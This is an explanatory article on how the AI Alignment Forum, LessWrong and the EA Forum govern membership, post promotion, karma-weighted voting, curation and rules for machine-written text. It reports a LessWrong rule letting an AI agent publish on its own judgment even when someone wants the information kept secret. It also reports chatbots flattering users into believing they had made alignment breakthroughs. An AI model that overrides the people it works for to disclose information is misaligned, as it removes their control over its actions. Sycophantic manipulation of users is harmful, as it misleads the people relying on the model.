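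The administrator also said, more plainly than the form did, that the team almost never invited people unless it trusted them a great deal and they had a long record of alignment work that it thought was good. The student didn't object to the high bar, but he asked for an acceptance rate or examples of records that had met it. He also asked whether his own record did. The administrator said the team had considered his record and decided that it didn't, at least without more highly relevant papers or excellent references.

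The administrator acknowledged that the team might have a blind spot for interpretability. That work was easier to publish in ordinary computer science venues than MIRI's kind of theory, so much of it was happening where the administrators didn't see it. The administrator wrote that the team might later change its policy and feel silly about having judged that the student fell short.

The standard has a serious weakness. If a good record means work the team already knows and values, the team will make most of its wrong rejections in the subfields it follows least, which are also where the forum has most to gain from a new curator.

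### Whether researchers would have joined an open forum

One reason the administrator gave for the high bar was that nearly every researcher the developers spoke to while planning the site said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because almost all open forums were so poor. For these researchers, the filter was nearly all of the site's value. Someone who had helped with the design added that it is much easier to open up a forum than to restrict it again, because if the quality of an open forum slowly declined, the team would have to exclude people who were used to taking part.

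The researchers' preference is believable, though the evidence for it comes from private conversations with people the developers hoped to recruit. According to the launch FAQ on LessWrong, the developers also asked people invited to the beta whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The average was 3.7, and only one of the 34 who replied chose a number below 3, so the link with an open site put off hardly any of them. However, the question wasn't about opening the Alignment Forum itself, and people who disliked the arrangement may not have replied.

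Even if researchers would have refused to join an open forum, that only justifies being selective about what appears on the site, which the student supported. He used "closed" to mean that outsiders had no working way to become members, whereas the administrator was defending a high bar for what readers saw. A forum can keep that bar and still answer the people who apply. The person who had worried about declining quality came to agree during the discussion, but couldn't see how to make membership more accessible without creating a lot of extra work.

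The student proposed splitting the Alignment Forum into one channel for members and another for new posters, so that members could find promising newcomers there instead of on LessWrong. The administrator worried that a completely separate site would lose its critical mass. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed because researchers didn't check them often enough, and many of the people the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong. The student found this plausible, but it was an objection to a separate site, and the student had proposed a second channel on the existing one. The administrator also said that the team was already struggling to keep up with its work and that good people to expand it were hard to find, which applies more directly to the proposal.

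### Trial periods and the cost of giving reasons

The student also suggested a trial period, in which outsiders could take part before the team decided whether to keep them. The administrator said that almost everyone who had experienced such a system disliked it. People hate losing something they have been given, and nearly everyone the team consulted expected unsuccessful candidates to be disappointed or angry, however clearly the team had warned them. The administrator had felt this way after internships that were never likely to lead to a job. Angry candidates might also attack the team in public, which would be stressful for the moderators and might discourage other people from joining.

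The student wondered whether failing a trial was worse than never getting one. He also said communities unwilling to hold trials made him slightly suspicious, because they might not want to grow. The team had heard from people who disliked trials but had no comparable information about people who had quietly given up on applying, who might be just as resentful. The complaint that started the discussion was mild, but it came from someone who had never had a trial.

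Explaining decisions was another obstacle because of the work involved. The administrator estimated that giving feedback on every post and comment would take two or three full-time staff. The alternative was to reject most things without giving a reason, which would make people feel powerless and lead them to demand explanations anyway.

That estimate looks high, given that the forum averaged about ten posts and comments a day over its first three years. Two or three people working eight-hour days could handle 64 to 96 items a day at 15 minutes each. The administrator must have expected many more submissions than the forum published, or had longer feedback in mind.

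The student asked for much less, such as one sentence of explanation for anyone who wanted to know why a post hadn't been promoted to the Alignment Forum. He argued that people told to expect one sentence would have no reason to be angrier than people who got nothing. He described the existing process for authors on LessWrong as "mainly a waiting-and-hoping game".

Authors could also use the chat button to ask the team whether it would promote a post, though few people seem to have known about this option. The administrator promised an answer within 24 hours. One or two people a month asked, and the administrator could easily have handled ten times as many requests, even if explaining every decision would have taken too much time.

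### The comparison with journals

The administrator was puzzled that anyone would call the Alignment Forum closed when academic publishing was harder to enter. An outsider could post on LessWrong, get replies within hours and ask an administrator to promote the post. Journals rarely let readers comment on papers, and people outside universities have trouble getting into the conferences where researchers discuss them. Membership was hard to obtain, but so is a seat on an editorial board, and the way journals choose their editors is at least as opaque.

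The student had experience of both systems. He thought he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it there, than to get the review onto the Alignment Forum. He also pointed out that anyone may submit to a journal or conference and, if the paper succeeds, take part in the discussion. Nobody has to become an editor first. (The field has since gained a journal of its own, which MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, declared open for submissions in October.)

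Rohin Shah suggested that how open the forum seems depends on what one compares it with. Published proceedings have an open submission process. But much of what happens on the forum resembles researchers' conversations at a conference, which are usually private. By that comparison the forum is unusually open, because anyone can read it. The comparison fits the student's case less well, since a survey of 70 papers is close to something a journal might publish.

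The administrator was probably right that posting on LessWrong took less effort than submitting to a journal. But an outsider was unlikely to discover that posting there was a way to submit work to the Alignment Forum. One commenter had always thought the Alignment Forum was easier to read than academic work, but concluded only after following the discussion that it was also easier to contribute to. Another had used the forum for some time without knowing that members regularly promoted comments from LessWrong.

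The website made the confusion worse. Visitors who hadn't logged in saw a comment box with a submit button under each post. If they wrote something and then logged in as non-members, the box vanished along with their text. The administrator called this a bug and a terrible experience, and said the team would fix it.

### Who does the promoting

During the same discussion, a member who had promoted a few comments but never another person's post was surprised to hear that members were supposed to be curators. The administrator replied that a few members did almost all the promoting. The team still had to be careful about whom it admitted, because any member could start promoting at any time.

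This weakens the case for such a high bar. If most members rarely promote anything, the forum could let many more people post and comment directly while leaving promotion to the few who do it. The software already lets non-members vote, and the earlier list of eight people shows that the team could restrict promotion separately. The administrators would still have to decide whom to trust to post without review, but they could accept more risk of admitting the wrong person because a poor post does less damage than a curator with poor judgement.

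Relying on so few people also makes it hard for authors to know what a lack of promotion means. A LessWrong user with one promoted post thought several of their other posts were more relevant to alignment, and asked whether every moderator had read and rejected them or whether nobody had noticed them. An administrator thought it was more likely that nobody had noticed them. One of the people who could promote posts admitted to doing it "pretty haphazardly", and wasn't sure they had ever promoted a post they didn't already know about. Authors who know the promoters therefore have an advantage, even if nobody intends to favour them.

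The student warned the team to avoid the impression of an "old boys' club", because membership depended so heavily on trust. Some of the evidence supports that description. The team took references into account, moderators looked for familiar names, and some people got in by attending the right event. Personal contacts also helped people get attention and information, but the team turned the student down even though he had a co-author who was a member and knew a moderator.

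It is reasonable to require that curators be trusted. But people can earn trust through published work or through acquaintance, and the administrators published no figures showing outsiders how much each counted. The acceptance rate and sample records that the student requested would have helped.

### The submission queue

By August 2021 the team was letting non-members submit posts and comments directly to the Alignment Forum. Each submission enters a review queue, and the administrators promise to accept or reject it within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. The submission appears on LessWrong during the review and stays there even if it is rejected. Authors can follow their pending submissions on their profile pages, according to Bloom in *AF Non Member Submission Success*.

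This answers the complaint about passive waiting, since the author asks for a decision and knows when to expect it. It also gives authors the short explanation the student had wanted. The administrator had been reluctant to introduce a queue because people might spend dozens of hours on a post that nobody would publish. Publishing everything on LessWrong straight away reduces that risk, because authors can get comments and votes even if the administrators reject their posts.

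One commenter suggested that members work through the queue together, as users of the programming site Stack Overflow do. The administrator wanted the team to run the queue first to learn what problems came up, and perhaps to ask for volunteers later. The administrator also warned that the team might have to withdraw the queue if it was too much work.

If several members are already discussing a submission on LessWrong, the administrators regard it as probably a good fit, according to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ. This gives them useful expert opinion with little effort. But members are more likely to notice a post by someone they have heard of, so unknown authors depend more on the administrators' own reading.

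The queue doesn't help authors who would rather stay off LessWrong. The student had not wanted the review to appear only there, because other academics would think of LessWrong as a site about rationality. The administrator considered letting authors choose to publish on the Alignment Forum or nowhere, but expected this to become messy. It is also unclear how the queue fits with first-post review on LessWrong, since according to the Alignment Forum's notice to non-members, everyone can see their submissions there immediately.

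The queue made it easier to submit work but not to become a member. In the 2021 FAQ, the administrators explained their standards more fully than the old form had, and said that working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify. They did not commit to answering people who asked to join.

### The rules in late 2026

Around 2023 an administrator wrote that the Alignment Forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion. It dated from a time when nearly everyone in the field had read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. Now that the field was much larger, the administrator rather wished that alignment researchers had another forum. The team expected to make changes within months, and might rename the site, close it or start a broader one.

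According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum was still running under the same name in November 2026, and its published rules on membership, promotion and submissions had not changed since 2021.

These are the official rules, but the text is too old to show how closely the team follows them. It still describes the forum as nearing its third birthday, though the forum has just passed its eighth. Neither the number of submissions nor the share administrators accept appears to be public, so outsiders can't check whether authors get an answer within three days.

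The Alignment Forum's stated membership of 50 to 100 people has not changed since 2018. At that time, its developers gave the same figure for everyone working in the field, so most of those people could have been members. The field is now much larger, so if the membership figure is still accurate, the forum leaves out most of the people in it.

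## How votes and editors decide which posts are read

Most LessWrong posts never reach the Alignment Forum, and how many people read them depends largely on votes. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, votes add up to a score called karma, and posts with more karma stay near the top of the front page longer. Moderators decide which posts can appear there by default and pick a few to email to readers.

### Karma and the weight of a vote

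Readers can vote a post or comment up or down. LessWrong asks them to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this", and to judge the contribution rather than its author. Holding the button down casts a strong vote. An EA Forum guide, replaced in 2022, suggested saving strong votes for things others should go out of their way to read or avoid. Both forums forbid mass voting, such as downvoting everything a particular user has written.

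A user's own karma is the sum of the karma on their posts and comments, and it determines how much their votes count. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, sets out the weights, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* has the same ones. These are some of the steps:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
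| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Normal votes are nearly equal, so most of the inequality comes from strong votes. A post can reach 54 points through normal votes from 54 newcomers or strong votes from six veterans. The highest vote weights matter less than they seem to. In the discussion of *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user was alarmed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders, but another pointed out that nobody on the EA Forum had even 25,000 karma, so the real maximum there was 9.

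LessWrong weights votes so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than people who have just signed up. This matters most when a news story brings in many visitors, who could otherwise outvote the regulars.

### Two equally good posts

In April 2024, LessWrong's team explained in *Take the wheel shoggoth* that since the site's relaunch it had sorted the front page with this formula:

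score = karma / (age + b)^a

The formula comes from Hacker News, a technology news site. The exponent a controls how fast posts sink as they age, and b keeps a brand-new post from getting a very high score. According to *Hacker's news ranking algorithm* (amix, 2013), Hacker News measures age in hours and by default sets b to 2 and a to 1.8. LessWrong may use other values, but these are enough to show how the formula behaves.

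Suppose two equally good posts, A and B, appear at the same time and each have 10 karma after an hour. A reader with 10,000 karma then strong-upvotes A, which adds 9 points. Suppose also that a post needs a score of at least 1 to stay on the front page, and that readers give each post 4 points an hour while it is there and none after it leaves.

| Hours since posting | A's karma | A's score | B's karma | B's score |
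|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.63 | 10 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 23 | 1.90 | 14 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.49 | 18 | 0.99 (drops off) |
| 4 | 31 | 1.23 | 18 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 35 | 1.05 | 18 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 39 | 0.92 (drops off) | 18 | 0.43 |
| 24 | 39 | 0.11 | 18 | 0.05 |

A finishes the day 21 points ahead. The strong vote accounts for 9 of those points, and the other 12 came from people who saw A after B had gone. Anyone who compared the scores a week later would probably assume A was the better post.

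The size of this advantage depends on the exponent, a. A post with twice the karma of another falls to the same score when its age plus b is 2^(1/a) times as large as the other's. That factor is 1.47 for an exponent of 1.8 and 1.78 for an exponent of 1.2, so a lead in karma keeps a post on the page proportionally longer if the site lets posts sink more slowly.

A reader of LessWrong's FAQ noticed the same problem with comments. Good early comments go to the top, where more people see and upvote them, while equally good late ones stay at the bottom. The reader suggested sorting comments by (upvotes + m) / (views + n), where m/n is the average number of upvotes per view. The constants stop a comment with one view and one upvote from jumping to the top. This formula would rank A and B almost equally, because the people who saw them liked them about equally.

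### Whether early votes influence later ones

The example assumes that readers ignore the score when they vote. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this assumption on a social news site. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had received the artificial upvote, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers tended to vote those comments back up.

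Since chance decided which comments got the extra vote, differences in quality can't explain the result. The effect could be larger on LessWrong, where a single early vote can be worth 9 points or more and also keeps a post in view. It could be smaller, because people who read a long technical post can judge it by more than its score. In the experiment, upvotes attracted more upvotes on comments about politics, culture and business, but not on comments about economics or information technology. Alignment research has something in common with both groups of topics. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on LessWrong or the EA Forum.

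### The frontpage and the personal blog

Before votes have much effect, a moderator sorts each new post into a category. According to LessWrong, a "Frontpage" post must be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, must not be about recent events, and must aim to explain rather than persuade. Other posts become "personal blogposts", which can be on any subject but don't appear in the main list of posts by default. To find one, readers have to change a setting, visit the author's profile or come across it in a feed of recent comments.

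These criteria are about subject and tone, so they can hide good work, such as a careful analysis of a new AI model or a well-argued case for a bill. Discussions of the community and of LessWrong itself also go on the personal blog. Someone who criticises the site's moderation therefore starts with a smaller audience than someone who writes about probability theory, however good the criticism is.

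The EA Forum had a milder version of this rule for posts about its own community. According to the forum's older guide, the front page ranked these posts by default as if they had 25 fewer points, so a post with 30 karma was ranked as if it had 5. The penalty applied to both criticism and praise of the community, but critics were probably trying to reach people who didn't already agree with them, so they had more to lose. According to *Improving Karma*, a 2022 forum post, the penalty was a good idea but gave authors a reason to avoid the "community" label.

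LessWrong also adjusts the ranking by topic. When AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else, the team gave a default boost to posts about rationality and about how the world works. Users can change these weights, but AI safety posts are at a slight disadvantage with readers who keep the defaults.

LessWrong announced its adjustments, but an outsider had to work out those on Hacker News by tracking the top 60 stories for several days. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), the published formula was mostly accurate, but the site was penalising 20% of its front-page stories. Stories it treated as controversial dropped sharply once they had 40 comments.

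### Curated posts and recommendations

LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts a week that they consider especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. These "curated" posts get a star and a place near the top of the home page, and are emailed to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. LessWrong says that over half of the subscribers typically open the email, so curation can bring a post more than 15,000 potential readers, however well it did on its first day.

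At three posts a week, moderators curate about 156 a year, or about 3% of the 5,330 posts published on LessWrong in 2022. They choose only from Frontpage posts, so an important post on a personal blog would have to move to the Frontpage first. The same small team also decides which newcomers to admit, so curation may not correct that team's blind spots.

The team has also tried to rely less on the ranking formula. *Take the wheel shoggoth* argued that the most important posts for a new visitor were very unlikely to all be from the past week or two. The team began testing software that recommends posts from the whole archive based on each user's reading and voting history. It acknowledged that people could no longer assume others had seen the same posts that day, that conversations might scatter, and that users would find it harder to work out why they were seeing a particular post. One commenter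 disliked adding more selection effects that nobody could inspect.

According to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, the software increased clicks on posts by 20–30% in a randomly chosen test group compared with a control group. The team found that it did this by showing people the posts with the most enticing titles. The team then required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old and another 30% to be at least a month old. This reduced clicks, but the team preferred the results. Later in 2024, it gave logged-in users a default front page with half the posts chosen by the recommendation software and half by the old formula.

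Votes didn't help the recommendation software tell good posts from clickbait, though the team had hoped they would, because people rarely voted and upvoted clickbait at least as much as other posts. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether votes track quality. The team had access to the site's data and no obvious reason to play down the value of karma, but they judged quality partly by looking through the recommendations and published no figures for this finding.

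The front page changed again in 2025 with a new feed, which Lightcone Infrastructure lists among its three biggest coding projects for LessWrong that year. According to *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*, the old site had so many separate sections that users missed things they would have liked to see. The feed mixes recent posts, events, bookmarks and other material based on an estimate of each user's interests. The more readers rely on the feed, the less an author can predict from karma alone who will see a post.

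### Looking back a year later

Posts that make a good first impression do well in early voting. LessWrong holds an annual review of older posts to find out which have lasting value. Users nominate posts with preliminary votes, write reviews of them, and then vote on those with at least one review.

According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 579 of that year's 5,330 posts (about 11%) received preliminary votes, which count as nominations. The 363 with at least two votes went on to the review phase, and 168 (about 3% of all posts) reached the final vote. The process can demote a post that was popular for a week and then turned out to be wrong, but it is less suited to finding a good post that nobody read, because someone has to remember a post to nominate it.

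The EA Forum ran a similar exercise, the Decade Review, in which users gave older posts between −9 and +9 points. *Improving Karma* compared the top 150 posts in that review with the top 371 by karma, with karma adjusted because older posts had fewer potential voters. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But more than half of the 150 posts were not among the 371.

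The correlation is difficult to interpret. Every post missing from the karma list received an arbitrary rank of 1,000, and a different number would have changed the result. The comparison also left out posts that were popular at first but did badly in the review. Even a perfect correlation would only have shown that the community still liked the same posts, since its members cast both sets of votes. The missing posts are more informative, because they suggest that readers who used karma to find the posts the community later valued most would have overlooked many of them.

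*Improving Karma* argues that broad posts get more votes than narrow ones, even if the narrow ones are worth more, because more readers can judge them. Nearly everyone has an opinion about the community or how to spend money, but few can check a detailed criticism of one grant programme. A commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts* replied that posts about the community can be valuable too, if they lead it to improve. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why specialised work should get fewer votes. The problem seems especially relevant to AI safety, where some of the most useful posts are technical and only a few dozen people may be able to evaluate them.

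*Improving Karma* also estimated that a better ranking would be worth around $8 million, mainly because good criticism might redirect large grants. One commenter found that the software had misinterpreted one of the inputs. After this was corrected, the average was still about $8 million, but there was a 50% chance of almost no benefit. The estimate is not strong evidence of the size of the problem, because much of it depends on guesses about how authors respond to karma.

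Another approach is to compare karma with an outside estimate of a post's value. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* did this for the first 10 winners of the EA Forum Prize, using one researcher's estimates of how much good research each post was worth. The author wanted only a very preliminary answer, and ten posts are too few for more than that. The sample also contained no bad posts, since all ten had won prizes.

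Scores are also hard to compare across years. In the discussion of *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, a user recalled that every vote on the EA Forum was worth one point until late 2018, when the forum introduced strong votes and heavier vote weights. The user believed the forum had never recalculated the old votes. A score of 40 from 2017 may therefore reflect more approval than a score of 40 today.

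### Familiar authors and shared views

Weighted votes could make a forum more insular. People gain karma by writing things that existing users like, and their own votes then count for more. If they favor writers they know and opinions they share, those writers gain karma and voting power in turn. *Revisiting the karma system* warned that this would make groupthink worse, because a fairly small number of people could influence which discussions are most visible.

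Karma measures quantity as well as quality. Someone who writes 1,000 comments that earn 10 points each gets as much voting power as someone who writes 100 posts that earn 100 each. Authors can gain a noticeable advantage without being unusually prolific. The user who wrote *Revisiting the karma system* had published fewer than a dozen posts but had a strong vote worth 5 points and was close to 6.

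Defenders reply that the scale is roughly logarithmic, so each increase in voting power takes much more karma. A user with 10,000 karma has 100 times the karma of a user with 100, but their strong vote is worth only three times as much. This keeps any one person from dominating a popular post, but it offers less protection to a new comment that only three people have read. In the discussion of *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user with a powerful vote complained that a couple of heavy downvotes could bury a reasonable comment deep in a thread on animal welfare. The user thought 8 points for a veteran was too many against 2 for a newcomer, and that 4 or 5 would be enough.

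Another participant in that discussion said weighted votes made the forum's moderation sustainable, and usually agreed when other users had voted a post below zero. The first point is plausible, since regular users can push bad posts out of sight without waiting for a moderator. Agreement with the downvotes is weaker evidence, for the same reason that agreement with most of LessWrong's rejections is. An established user is also more likely than a newcomer to share the tastes of other established users.

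LessWrong responded most directly to the worry about shared views by adding a separate agreement vote on comments, which it still described as an experiment in July 2022. A reader can now upvote a comment as worth reading and also mark it as wrong. Before that, a single vote covered both judgments, so a well-argued minority view could score poorly just because most people disagreed with it. The separate vote makes it easier to be fair, but someone who dislikes a comment's conclusion can still downvote it on both scales. LessWrong also introduced the agreement vote for comments but not for posts, even though falling off the front page hurts posts most.

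Curation and the annual review can help posts that were overlooked at first, because neither depends on a post's first few hours. But moderators and long-standing users strongly influence both, so these processes are better at correcting bad luck than a bias the whole community shares.

A fairer test of the weights would recalculate old rankings with every vote counted equally and check which authors and opinions moved up. The forums have the data, though neither appears to have published this comparison for everyday votes. If the two rankings were almost the same, the argument about weights would matter much less.

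Some proposed reforms would concentrate influence further. *Improving Karma* suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism could choose about 50 trusted accounts and let readers see a ranking based only on their votes. That might help good technical posts that most users can't judge, but it would give the Centre even more control over whose opinions count. The post also suggested letting each reader choose whose votes to count. Readers could then follow specialists or critics without imposing that choice on anyone else, though they might choose voters who agree with them.

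Another option was to rank new posts by forecasts of how well they would do in a later review. LessWrong has moved some way towards this. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure was directing donors to the posts forecast to win its review of that year's posts. Forecasts could help a post that deserved more early karma than it got, if some forecasters read it. But they would also reproduce any bias in the review, because a forecaster who expects voters to overlook an unfamiliar author has good reason to predict a low score.

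## Machine-written submissions and the rule that authors write their own words

First-post review, voting and curation all depend on somebody reading a post. Readers could once guess quickly which posts deserved their time, because a long, well-organised post usually meant that its author had spent hours on the subject. Language models can now produce similar text in seconds, so length and polish are much weaker evidence of thought. LessWrong and the EA Forum have both responded with rules for machine-written text, meaning text that a language model produced or substantially rewrote.

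In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, an early proposal for LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer gives readers nothing they couldn't have got from the chatbot themselves. Gwern had no objection to AI help if a person then checked and improved the result.

LessWrong had compared a newcomer's first post to an admissions essay, and there is now good evidence of how AI has changed admissions essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme prohibited AI use, but 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly machine-written. After the release of ChatGPT, the essays' grammar, style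 and clarity improved a lot, while more substantive qualities, such as answering the question and showing leadership, improved only modestly. Anyone who judged applicants by the polish of their essays would therefore have learned less about them than before.

Fluent text also makes bad ideas harder to spot. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay for newcomers to LessWrong, warns that chatbots tend to praise an idea whether or not it is good. A paper written with one therefore reads much the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless. Readers who have read dozens of worthless papers stop reading at the first signs of an AI style, and miss the occasional good one.

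### The load on LessWrong's moderators

In 2025, LessWrong was getting about a dozen obviously machine-written posts a day. Moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or about 25 to 75 seconds per post. Working out which ones contained a good idea would have taken hours. The main practical reason for requiring authors to write their own words is that moderators can apply the rule without evaluating the argument.

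Rejected posts jumped in March, during that year's surge in submissions. Lightcone Infrastructure attributes the jump to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users. Lightcone also says language models were sending hundreds to thousands of people a day to LessWrong, recommending it as a good place to talk about AI. Some chatbots had convinced users that they had made an alignment breakthrough together, then recommended posting it on LessWrong. Lightcone didn't want to turn all these visitors away, because some might become valuable contributors.

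Software now does most of the rejecting. In early 2026, a user searched the public log and found only about 12 manual rejections for machine writing in the previous six months. The same user counted 507 accepted posts in February. If a dozen machine-written posts a day were still arriving, they made up about 40% of that month's submissions, excluding posts rejected for other reasons. The share among first posts was probably higher, because established users wrote many of the accepted posts.

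### What each forum allows

Under LessWrong's first policy on AI writing, adopted on 24 March 2025, authors could use AI as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guideline, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited AI text could go in a labelled collapsible section, as long as the post made sense without it.

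The time guideline required authors to give a 2,000-word post at least 40 minutes of attention, five times the 8 minutes it would take to read at 250 words a minute. That meets Gwern's standard, but moderators couldn't check how long anyone had spent. They could check the style, and LessWrong later admitted that this had made the policy "a de-facto ban on LLM use". Moderators had enforced the policy fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones.

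In March 2026, LessWrong replaced most of this with a definition of machine-written text. The definition includes anything a model wrote, even if a person revised it afterwards, and anything a person wrote that a model then substantially revised. It excludes computer code and human writing that a model lightly edited. Authors may use AI to find facts and develop arguments, provided they write the text themselves. They may borrow a useful term from a chatbot, but not whole phrases.

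Authors must put machine-written text in a marked block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Software scores the rest of the post and automatically rejects the post if the score is above a threshold. Automatic rejection used to apply only to new users. The team extended it to established users and lowered the threshold at the same time.

LessWrong holds first-time writers to a stricter rule but states it in two ways. A note on the 2025 policy bars them from using any AI text in their submissions. According to the March 2026 announcement, a new user's post that is mostly marked blocks is "pretty unlikely" to be approved, which leaves moderators some discretion. Newcomers are safer assuming the ban is absolute.

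The 2025 rules for AI agents, programs that can use the site by themselves, remain in force. An agent can post only with a human collaborator who puts in substantial thought and vouches for the result. The one exception is that an agent can post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. This applies even if somebody wants the information kept secret.

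The EA Forum (2026) chose a milder approach and in spring 2026 began asking authors to disclose machine-written text at the top of their posts. Some authors disclosed AI help that the policy didn't cover, while others claimed to have substantially edited low-effort machine-written posts. On 3 July the forum dropped the requirement and began labelling posts automatically with Pangram, a commercial detector its moderators had already been using to settle doubtful cases. Authors can see the label while drafting and can ask the moderators to change it. The forum doesn't label comments or short "quick takes".

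| | LessWrong, March 2025 | LessWrong, March 2026 | EA Forum, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text | Allowed if the author edits and vouches for it, or in a labelled collapsible section | Allowed only in marked blocks or separate collapsible sections | Allowed |
| Who marks it | The author | The author | Software |
| First-time writers | No AI text, under a note added to the policy | Approval unlikely if the post is largely machine-written | Same labels, and moderators review the first post |
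| Result of a high detector score | Automatic rejection for new users by early 2026 | Automatic rejection for all users | "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written" |

The EA Forum lets readers decide whether to open a labelled post, but its moderators move low-quality and off-topic posts off the front page. They expect nearly all fully machine-written posts to be low-quality or off-topic. Neither forum appears to have changed its policy since July.

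LessWrong's blocks for marking machine-written text also caused a dispute. They used a slightly different font, and several readers couldn't tell where they ended. Habryka had made the difference subtle on purpose, because an obtrusive label would discourage people from using AI openly. Another moderator wanted the blocks to look like quotations, so that skimmers wouldn't mistake them for the author's words. Authors have some reason to fear a conspicuous label. In the admissions study, staff gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were machine-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the essays' quality.

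### The argument about testimony

LessWrong's case for the March 2026 policy draws on an essay by TsviBT (2025), *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. Its central argument has four steps:

1. When people share words, readers care mainly about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, machine-written text doesn't have that kind of thinking behind it.
3. Machine-written text therefore can't do what a person's words do in a conversation.
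4. People therefore shouldn't share it as if somebody had written it.

According to TsviBT, a person who makes a claim in public also implies that they have good reasons for it, that it is relevant, and that they will answer questions about it. Readers remember who has been right about which subjects, and they also need to know where claims come from. If Bob calls Alice a cheat and Carol calls her a liar, their claims are much weaker evidence if both are relying on Eve than if they are independent witnesses. A language model blends claims from many sources, so readers can't trace them back.

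How much machine authorship matters depends on the kind of post. One commenter imagined a post containing an easily checked counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It would be just as valuable if a machine had written it. But a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-hand accounts of abuses would be worthless if a machine had made them up. Alignment posts often contain both kinds of material, such as a proof that readers can check and the author's account of which approaches seemed promising. LessWrong's definition exempts code but not proofs, although the argument about testimony hardly applies to a proof that readers can verify.

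The second step drew the most objections. Commenters pointed out that GPT-5 could already look up information, write code and correct its own mistakes. TsviBT replied that models still lacked the deeper processes by which people create new concepts. That claim is difficult to test, and it is a poor basis for a lasting rule when AI systems are improving quickly.

TsviBT argues that even if language models have minds, their words aren't the testimony of the person who publishes them. LessWrong's moderators rely on this claim rather than the stronger one that models lack minds. They worry that when a reader asks why an author is so confident about something, the author will realise that the model added the confidence.

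The weaker claim applies equally to human ghostwriters. An EA Forum commenter said that busy senior researchers sometimes talk through their ideas with a junior colleague who then writes the article, and saw no reason to treat AI differently. One of TsviBT's readers agreed that the objection also applies to ghostwriters, but thought it had never become a problem because they cost much more than a chatbot. The price difference explains why forums need a rule now, but it doesn't show that a researcher who uses AI as carefully as a good ghostwriter is misleading anyone.

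TsviBT also argues that authors have no need for machine-written text. If the text contains surprising claims that the author hasn't checked, they shouldn't publish it. If the author has checked them, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little point in publishing it. The argument is weakest in assuming that anyone who understands a subject can write about it better than a model can, since some people think well but write slowly or in a second language.

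### Researchers who dictate and edit with AI

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, often dictates a complete rough draft. Nanda gives the recording to Gemini, Google's language model, with samples of earlier writing and instructions to preserve the author's voice, and edits the result. In a comment on the March 2026 LessWrong announcement, Nanda listed four popular posts written with substantial AI help and asked whether each would have had to go entirely inside a marked block. If so, Nanda would have broken the rule or published them on a personal blog.

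The moderators said the posts were fine. Habryka considered transcription a different use of AI, which the team hadn't had in mind. Light editing afterwards was also acceptable. All four posts scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Nanda suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. One moderator called this roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because even users with high karma often misjudged their own posts. Authors who are unsure can ask the moderators before publishing.

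This seems like a sensible result for Nanda, but no one could have predicted it from the definition alone. In practice, moderators also consider the detector's score and their own sense of whether a text sounds machine-written. A well-known researcher can get a quick clarification in the comments, but a newcomer whose post the software has just rejected may not know there is anything to clarify.

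An earlier case supports Nanda's view that careful authors can keep their testimony intact. In 2025, LessWrong's moderators curated a post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris had produced the text with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited it substantially. A critic argued that two first-person passages, including one about spending a lot of time online as a teenager, would lose their value if a machine had written them. Shlegeris then published his draft from before he used the AI, and it contained both passages word for word. Readers could confirm that he had written them only because he had kept the draft.

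### Writing in a second language

Advice for non-native English speakers differs between the forums. The EA Forum recommends using a model to find grammatical mistakes, and its examples of good practice include having the model redraft the whole post, as long as the author discloses this. On LessWrong, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advises using AI only to correct clear-cut typos. It argues that readers now find broken English less suspicious than an AI style, and that AI translation is probably a bad idea.

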